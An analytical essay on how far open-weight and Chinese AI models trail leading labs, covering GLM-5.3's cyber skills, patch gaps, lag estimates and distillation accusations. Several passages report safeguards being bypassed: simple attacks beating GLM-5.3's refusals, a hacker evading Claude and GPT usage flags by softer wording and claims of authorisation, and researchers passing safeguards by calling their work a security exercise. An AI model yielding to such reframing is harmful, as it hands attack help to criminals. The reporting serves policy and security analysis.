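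On 17 September, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues report. Anthropic published its own analysis twelve days later. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit.

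GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview seem to have been close in their ability to build exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On Epoch AI's broader measure of cyber skill, Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind the best closed models. Anthropic and its competitors had kept improving their models in the meantime.

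Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its finding that a cheaper rival is dangerous and its own models are safe deserves some suspicion. But independent testers found much the same about GLM-5.3's safeguards. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attack scenarios, based partly on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. It never completed the other ten, but this was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

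Irregular's results also make scores for finding flaws harder to interpret. In a separate test with flaws added to open-source code, the model's memory of the original code played a part in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that has memorised the original can spot a change without being equally good at finding flaws in unfamiliar code. Irregular had seen the same effect in closed models, so this doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

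Better safeguards might not have made much difference after the release, because people with the weights may be able to train refusals out of a model fairly easily, as a researcher told Karnofsky in 2022. Safeguards on the version that Z.ai hosts can still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run their own. But someone determined to misuse GLM-5.3 can download it, so the two weeks before the release were probably a more important protection than any refusals Z.ai trained into the model.

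### When the fix gives the flaw away

Glasswing's partners protect people by fixing flaws, but a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Users remain exposed until they receive the update. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on six versions of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. They gave the model only the information that was public when each version was released. It produced a working attack on every version, and each attack would have let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

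Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox study cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, so a criminal starting from nothing might pay more than $1,000 for the first attack. The researchers spent a similar amount trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed. They don't take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

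No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers, who had described the work as a security exercise. An attacker could easily do the same. Attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, undisclosed flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October.

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers release fixes faster and keep them private until release. Firefox and Chrome already send out updates every week. But if a fix became public a week before the update and an attacker needed two days to build an attack from it, users would still be exposed for five days. Keeping fixes private may also become less effective, because AI is getting better at working out what has changed in a program from the finished version alone.

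Glasswing could therefore make some users less safe for a while. As its partners fix more flaws, they publish more clues, and by September anybody could download a model able to use those clues. Partners still have good reason to fix flaws, since attackers with GLM-5.3 could also find them without clues. But a leader that wants its head start to help defenders probably has to help them deliver updates as well as find flaws. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

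### Whether the restraint was worth it

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that followers had already made restricting access pointless. Uren wrote on 26 June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In Uren's view, ordinary hacking no longer needed a frontier model, and governments should prepare for a world in which everybody has something as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer.

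Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also thinks the attention was misplaced. No single task, such as finding new flaws, limits most of the criminal economy. Criminals could gain more from a model they can run privately that helps with many stages of an attack, even if it isn't the best at any of them. If so, withholding the model that is best at finding flaws leaves much of the danger in place.

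Still, Uren's "moot" was premature for Mythos itself. The strongest open-weight model at the time was probably GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released ten days earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's cyber skills at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Uren agreed that attackers couldn't yet just tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. Open-weight models don't seem to have come close to Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits until August.

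Uren's advice is also compatible with Glasswing. If governments can't keep dangerous models from attackers for long, they should tighten security across public and private systems, which is roughly what an adaptation buffer is for. The months of restraint were useful to the extent that defenders made such improvements before GLM-5.3 came out. Defenders clearly made some, but a count of 97 fixes in May doesn't show how many they made in total or how many they would have made anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos.

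Anthropic's restraint also worked partly because other leading companies were careful. By June, OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that Axios reported was outperforming Mythos 5 on key tests. If OpenAI had offered it to everyone without controls, Anthropic's restraint would have given defenders much less time. That time therefore depended on what Anthropic's closest competitor did, as well as on how far behind the open-weight publishers were.

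A less favourable possibility is that Anthropic's announcement gave its followers a goal. A company that hears AI can build exploits knows the goal is achievable. Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by having it practise in controlled environments. It announced the model only two months after releasing GLM-5.2 and used the same base model for both. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

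That timing is weak evidence for the idea. Z.ai could see from other companies' models and from public benchmarks that cyber skills were valuable. Irregular had observed progress on multistage attacks in closed models since GPT-5.2 in December 2025, four months before the Mythos announcement. Z.ai also wrote that the model's cyber skills had developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training, which suggests that it didn't fully plan the result. The evidence doesn't show how much of the result came from what Z.ai learned from the announcement, from work it would have done anyway, or from possible distillation.

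Staying silent would have had a drawback too. Anthropic could hardly have organised about 50 partners to search the world's most important software without other companies finding out, so it would have had to tell fewer people and run a smaller programme, and defenders would have fixed fewer flaws. The announcement did more harm than good only if it brought GLM-5.3's release forward by enough to outweigh Glasswing's work. That seems unlikely if the release came only a week or two earlier. If it came three months earlier, defenders lost about 40 percent of the nearly eight months they would otherwise have had, and the balance is much harder to judge.

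The announcement may also have encouraged Z.ai to be more careful. Z.ai's two-week delay and its early access for security partners look like a brief version of Glasswing. Nobody has shown that Z.ai was copying Anthropic, and it may have wanted to avoid blame or advertise the model's abilities. If Z.ai was following Anthropic's example, that example persuaded it to wait two weeks but did not persuade it to withhold the weights.

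### Attacks so far

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to the model. Blanco takes this observation from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The observation does count against predictions of immediate disaster.

An attack that uses a downloaded model may leave no evidence of which model was used. Anthropic can search its records for criminals who use Claude, but Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies of its models. Victims also take time to discover attacks and may not disclose them. A month without a public case is therefore much stronger evidence that there were no spectacular attacks than that there were no quiet ones.

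The best-documented case from before GLM-5.3 involved closed models. Uren describes how a single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The hacker wasn't very skilled, and often gave vague instructions and left the rest to the AI. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker got around this with milder wording and by insisting that the work was authorised.

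Researchers learned all this from a copy of the hacker's files, which they obtained from a computer used in the attacks. More careful criminals would be harder to study. The case also complicates Anthropic's comparison of Claude and GLM-5.3, because a closed model with safeguards had already given a low-skilled attacker a great deal of help, though Claude's newer safeguards may be much better. Uren thinks that hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model running on a local computer.

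### Dangers that nobody can patch

Cybersecurity is a relatively favourable case for defence because a company that finds a flaw can write a fix, test it and send it to millions of computers, sometimes within a week. Nobody can do that for the human body, so if an AI helped someone design a new virus, the first step in the defence might be to develop a vaccine, which people would then have to manufacture and distribute.

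A stronger model may not be enough to defend against attacks made with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AI that predicts protein structures. Even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one. They think the spread of models in fields that favour attackers this heavily could be an unacceptable risk.

The leader may not come first in biology either. The protein-prediction system AlphaFold used about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, which OpenAI developed in the same year. A small group could build a specialised tool like that before the leader had the same capability, so nobody would get the early warning that the adaptation buffer depends on.

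Toner nevertheless thinks adaptation is worth pursuing in biology, and wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for one danger, since AI companies' own tests suggested that models would soon help novices create known pathogens. Protective equipment and disease monitoring work against many pathogens, so governments can prepare before they know which one will appear. But these preparations take longer than a software update, and four or five months of notice, about what Glasswing had, would not be nearly enough to complete most of them.

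Adaptation works even less well against AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Toner explicitly leaves this danger out of the argument, because people have long experience with bad actors using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. A leading developer could use trusted AI to look for dangerous systems elsewhere, as Magma does in Karnofsky's second phase, but it would first have to make that AI trustworthy. That would use up part of its lead, and every month it took would leave the rest of the world less time to prepare.

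## How far behind the followers are

A leader needs to know how long its lead is, whether it uses the time for its own safety work or for the world's defences. People disagreed sharply about this in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A week later, a joint test of K3's hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, put the model well below the leading American ones (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Both findings can be right, because a follower may catch up in one skill long before another.

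### How to measure a lag

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find the first leading model that scored as high as the follower's new model and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release.

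By 3 December, it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag was counted from a fixed date in September, so it grew by a day for each day that the best open-weight score stayed at 337.

The lag falls again when the follower releases a better model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 about 100 days before those of K3.1 Pro, and K3 was 95 days behind at the time. If Moonshot released nothing better in between, its lag grew to about 195 days, then dropped to 64 when the K3.1 Pro weights came out. Its lag over those 100 days would have averaged about 145 days. An estimate that uses only release days therefore makes a follower look closer than it usually is.

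Leading models also improve in jumps. If the first leading model to match a follower is much better than the follower, the leader probably passed the follower's level earlier, between two releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) therefore gives a range for the lag, based on the release dates of the leading models just below and just above the follower.

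All these figures measure past lags, but a leader planning a pause needs a forecast of how long its rivals will take to reach its current level. That forecast can differ a lot from the measured lag after the leader makes an unusually large jump. In July, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the American frontier, but that Moonshot and Z.ai would each take more than eight months from the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to match it.

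K3.1 Pro may have beaten that forecast. Epoch AI, a research group, gives Fable 5.1 a higher score than scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro was as good as Fable 5.1, Moonshot needed only about seven months. But K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on a different index, and Moonshot's previous model looked much stronger on Artificial Analysis's measures than on Epoch AI's.

### Months behind and points behind

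Defenders can use the lag in months to work out how long they have to prepare. Progress isn't steady, though, so the lag doesn't measure how much more the leader's model can do.

In Raschka's scores for 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 14 points ahead of it, and Claude Fable 5.2 was another 31 points ahead. Each gap represented a lag of about three months, but the second covered roughly twice as many points because the leading models had improved much faster in the autumn than in the summer.

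Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A follower that stayed four months behind throughout would therefore have fallen further behind in capability.

A model that is only a short time behind in general ability can also be far behind in a dangerous skill. In the UK AISI / CAISI test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Another test asked models to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 still wasn't harmless, since it completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten.

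### The main estimates

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one. Epoch AI used the index in October 2025 and again in May 2026 to estimate how far behind open-weight models were. In a separate analysis, it compared Chinese models with American ones.

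Government testers use their own sets of tasks. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers both models' hacking skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report results from a cybersecurity version of the ECI in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Source | Date | Measure | Who is behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
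| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI | Open-weight models since 2023 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | ECI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | CAISI's tests, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | CAISI's tests, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
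| CAISI | July 2026 | CAISI's tests, cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | AISI's tests, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |

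In CAISI's rows, the months for GLM-5.2 are the gap between its release in June 2026 and the releases of the models it roughly matched. Those were GPT-5.2 overall, released in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, released in February 2026.

### Why the estimates disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as catching up. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and treated an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This test is deliberately generous to allow for noisy scores. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher outright would increase the average lag from four months to six.

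The groups of followers differ too. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, while open-weight models were only three months behind over much the same period. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the open-weight average also includes American models. Epoch AI rated one of these, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, level with the best closed model for a while in 2024, which reduced the open-weight lag to zero. The Chinese lag never reached zero over that period, and its average includes the 14 months that Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4.

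Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind. The earlier estimate had a range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking problems but nearly seven months behind on long attacks that a model has to plan and carry out alone. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests, and it can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long job. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short problems and did worse on the long attacks than a model released seven months earlier. In CAISI's overall comparison, it was eight months behind.

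Estimates of the lag varied most for Kimi K3. At its announcement, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes, but it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Short coding and agent tasks, which Kimi K3 was good at, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index.

Estimates for hacking agree more closely. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that put open models 5.7 months behind, within AISI's range.

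It is less clear whether followers are catching up over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company makes an advance, such as models that reason at length before answering, and stays ahead until others work out how to copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Three eras are too few, though, to support much of a forecast.

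### The nearest rival is another American company

Most of these estimates compare open-weight or Chinese models with the best closed model. A plan built around one leading developer also depends on the gap between the best and second-best closed models, which is tiny.

In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of the ECI with 169 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. In the first five months of 2026, an eight-point gap between open and closed models corresponded to a four-month lag, or about two points a month. At that rate, Google was roughly six weeks behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but its three-point deficit is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score.

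Positions can also change quickly. Google's best new model in early September was a smaller one that had scored 157. So on public evidence, nobody could confidently call either Anthropic or OpenAI the leader in October, and neither had a measurable lead over the other that it could use up.

### Tests that followers train for

Public benchmark scores probably make followers look closer than they are. A company that knows which benchmarks people watch can train its models to do well on them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason.

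GLM-5.2 seems to be an example. Z.ai ranked its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would put it three weeks to two months behind. On a software test that CAISI wrote and never published, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of more than four months. GLM-5.2 also came closer to GPT-5.5 on a well-known public coding benchmark (75 percent against 81) than on CAISI's private one (42 percent against 78). The private test may be harder, so training for the public test may not explain the whole difference.

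Companies also choose which results to announce. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that the list included no tests of hacking or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark.

Other errors can make the gap look larger than it is. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try hard to get the best performance out of them.

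### Models that nobody outside can test

The larger distortion comes from models that the leaders keep to themselves, because outsiders can score only the released ones.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, although scaling01 notes that it may not have been exactly the same version. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, in June, about 15 weeks after the internal version. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 about 25 weeks after that. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5 in February, Amazon was about 40 weeks behind Anthropic rather than 25.

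Followers also keep models private before release, so the true lag is the public lag plus the time the leader keeps its model private, minus the time the follower does. If the public lag is four months, and the leader waits three months before releasing while the follower waits one, the true lag is six months. Z.ai and Moonshot each published weights within about two weeks of announcing their models last summer, but it is unknown how long they had used those models internally before that.

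By December, the leaders had disclosed a little more by publishing pretraining loss figures in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and Kaplan's reply. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, appear at the end of Anthropic's charts. The November model scored much higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November.

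Both companies were ahead of their public products, but the charts don't show which company led. OpenAI measured loss on text from its private code, which rivals can't use to score their models. Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference is almost three times the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

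### Whether automated research would widen the lag

If AI systems speed up AI research, the company with the best ones should pull ahead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's new code by May 2026. But *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other kinds of work and on computing power for experiments.

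An advantage of that size adds up slowly. A leader moving at 1.2 times the normal speed makes 14.4 months of ordinary progress in a year, so it would gain 2.4 months on a follower that had no help from AI. A follower already moving at 1.15 times the normal speed, perhaps by using the leader's own public models, would fall behind by only about two and a half weeks over the same year.

Much stronger AI researchers would have a larger effect, though not necessarily on the lag in months. Suppose each company's speed depends only on how good its own AI is, and the follower is four months behind. The follower then goes through the same acceleration four months after the leader, so the lag stays at four months. But if the leader is moving at ten times the normal speed, it makes 40 months of ordinary progress in those four months. The leader could therefore have a vastly more capable system even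 though its lead in months hadn't grown.

The lag would grow if the follower lacked something the leader had, and shrink if the follower could copy the leader's discoveries. According to Kaplan's figures, which are relevant to both possibilities, better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far fewer operations, as 机器之心 reports.

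Followers aren't hopelessly far from that scale. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of Kaplan's figure. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that xAI used more than 80 times as much computation to train Grok 4. A follower that learns the right methods may therefore match an earlier leading model without an enormous training run.

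However, somebody has to discover the methods first. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with more chips can test more ideas and, once AI does the research, run more AI researchers. Kaplan's evidence therefore suggests that a lead in chips matters more for making the next advance than for copying an existing one. Automated research would lengthen the lag if leaders could keep their discoveries secret, and might shorten it if the discoveries got out quickly.

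The leaders appear to have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years from 2022. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes a similar jump at Anthropic with Mythos Preview. But the followers haven't clearly fallen further behind. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits after only four months, and Moonshot's lag at release on Raschka's measure fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 with K3.1 Pro. If the leaders are pulling away, it is mostly with models they haven't released.

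### How the evidence compares with the plans

Karnofsky gave Magma a lead of six to 24 months. The evidence supports at most the lower part of that range, and only against open-weight and Chinese developers. These developers have recently trailed the leader by about two to eight months on general ability, and perhaps by a few more months when models the leader keeps private are counted. Greenblatt's Plan C assumes a lead of two to nine months, which fits these followers much better.

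The leader's American rivals were between zero and about six weeks behind on public scores in October, which fits neither plan's range. If a company has to keep two months in reserve for after the handoff, as in the earlier example, a lead that short leaves no time to pause. The leader could be further ahead than public scores show, but its rivals could also be hiding progress.

If the leading American companies paused together, the Chinese lag would set the limit instead. A lag of three to eight months, with two months kept in reserve, would allow a pause of one to six months. That calculation uses general test scores to estimate how soon a follower could automate its own research, and they may be a poor guide. Kimi K3 was months behind on the ECI in July, but according to scaling01 it was already level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level chip code that makes AI experiments run faster.

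## How much followers depend on the leader, and what disclosure gives away

The estimate that leading American companies could pause together for one to six months assumes that Chinese followers would keep up their present speed in the meantime. They might slow down too, because some of their progress may come from copying American work, and they would run short of things to copy during a pause. A follower that does its own research would carry on as before.

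### A simple model of copying

Suppose a follower makes *a* + *bG* units of progress a month, where *G* is the gap between it and the leader, *a* is the progress it makes by itself, and *b* is the rate at which it closes the gap by copying. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the leader advances one unit a month and is four units ahead. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in (1/*b*) × ln(1 + *bG*/*a*) months, or in *G*/*a* months if it copies nothing.

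| Follower | *a* | *b* | If the leader stops | If the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0 | Catches up in 4 months | Overtakes after 8 months |
| Partly dependent | 0.4 | 0.15 | Catches up in about 6.1 months | Gap shrinks towards 0.7 units |
| Only copies | 0 | 0.25 | Never quite catches up | Gap shrinks towards 2 units |

Before the leader slows down, these followers' results look the same. Each advances one unit a month (0.4 + 0.15 × 4 = 1 for the partly dependent one) and stays four months behind. A leader that measures a four-month lag could therefore have four months, six months or much longer in which to pause safely.

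The follower that only copies halves the gap about every 2.8 months, so after a year it would be only 0.2 units behind. For most purposes, that is close enough to count as having caught up, even though the gap never fully closes.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long two countries could sustain a verified pause, models the follower in a similar way. The follower copies more when the gap is wider, and this copying adds to its own research. The paper fixes the lag at six months and assumes that the follower is keeping pace when the pause begins, so assuming less copying means assuming that the follower does more research itself.

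Copying alone can't take a follower past the leader, because *bG* falls to zero as the gap closes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes much the same point about companies that are short of computing power. They can replicate a leader's innovations or train on its models' outputs, but those methods mainly help them catch up. To overtake the leader, they would have to improve algorithms and data faster than it does.

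The model's main weakness is that it treats *a* as fixed. A company with less to copy might put more effort into its own research. If the partly dependent follower raised *a* from 0.4 to 0.6 when the leader stopped, it would catch up in 4.6 months instead of 6.1.

### Published methods and proof that something works

Followers can most easily copy the knowledge that an approach works. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the following January. By Raschka's measure, R1 trailed the leader's matching model by 130 days, which is almost exactly the time between o1's first release and R1's.

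OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning. But Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, points out that DeepSeek had also trained a version of its own model without starting from examples of reasoning, using only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That version was less efficient and slightly odd, but it worked. DeepSeek may therefore have needed little from OpenAI beyond evidence that this kind of training was worth a serious attempt.

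DeepSeek then published its method. A follower that already has such a method keeps it during a pause, so the leader can withhold only later discoveries.

Microsoft AI (2026) provides some evidence that a company can build a capable model without copying another model's outputs. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distillation from other companies' models, and published a detailed account of how. The model scored 97 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Beren is moderately sceptical that Microsoft removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its data, because so much of that reasoning is now on the internet. Microsoft also has far more computing power than most followers, so its success doesn't show that Moonshot could do the same.

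Leaders also learn from followers. One reader of a post about distillation noted that Chinese developers tend to publish their methods and models, which Anthropic can use to improve its own products. A leader that stopped exchanging ideas would lose some of this knowledge.

### What distillation can teach

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill competitors' models without permission.

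*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways a follower can use a stronger model. The follower can extract the model's step-by-step reasoning, or have the model write training examples, clean other data, or grade a weaker model's answers. Grading is important because it can help with reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than copy another model's.

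*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, could learn from reasoning written by three stronger commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model scored 0.76 percent without extra training and 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers alone. After training on the commercial models' reasoning, it scored between 52 and 55 percent. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 11 percent after training on questions and answers and only 12 to 16 percent after training on reasoning.

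Part of the jump on GSM8K may reflect the small model learning to present its answers properly, since 0.76 percent is a suspiciously low score for school problems. Still, the experiment shows why companies hide their models' reasoning. The small model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full version, and generally even less from answers alone.

### The accusations of 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to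 DeepSeek.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower like MiniMax begins learning from a leader's release almost immediately.

The American government soon took up the accusations. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. In July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).

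On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was likely aware of it. Three weeks later, OpenAI linked part of another distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

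DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce answered the September advisory the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

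The release dates cast doubt on the July accusation. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher for K3, because collecting a stronger model's answers is only the start of a long training process. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) also pointed to a lack of evidence, and some highlighted K3's own technical innovations. Older Claude models are more plausible teachers, given the millions of exchanges Anthropic had already reported.

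### How much distillation shortens the lag

Nobody has a reliable estimate, measured in months, of how much followers depend on the leader. Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges Anthropic reported came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. His estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If the average was only 1,000, the total would be about 16 billion.

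A third of Lambert's total would be about eight to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek-R1. CNAS overstates the difference when it argues that even a third would exceed that figure "by orders of magnitude". The companies' shares of the total were also very unequal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to at most 3.75 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. The case for a large effect is much stronger for MiniMax.

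CNAS admits that nobody can cleanly measure the effect of distillation. Researchers would have to train a Chinese company's model twice, with and without the copied data. They don't have that data, and the test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that companies wouldn't run such large campaigns unless they worked. That seems right, but it only shows that distillation is worth the money, since a company might use it because it is cheap and still be able to manage without it.

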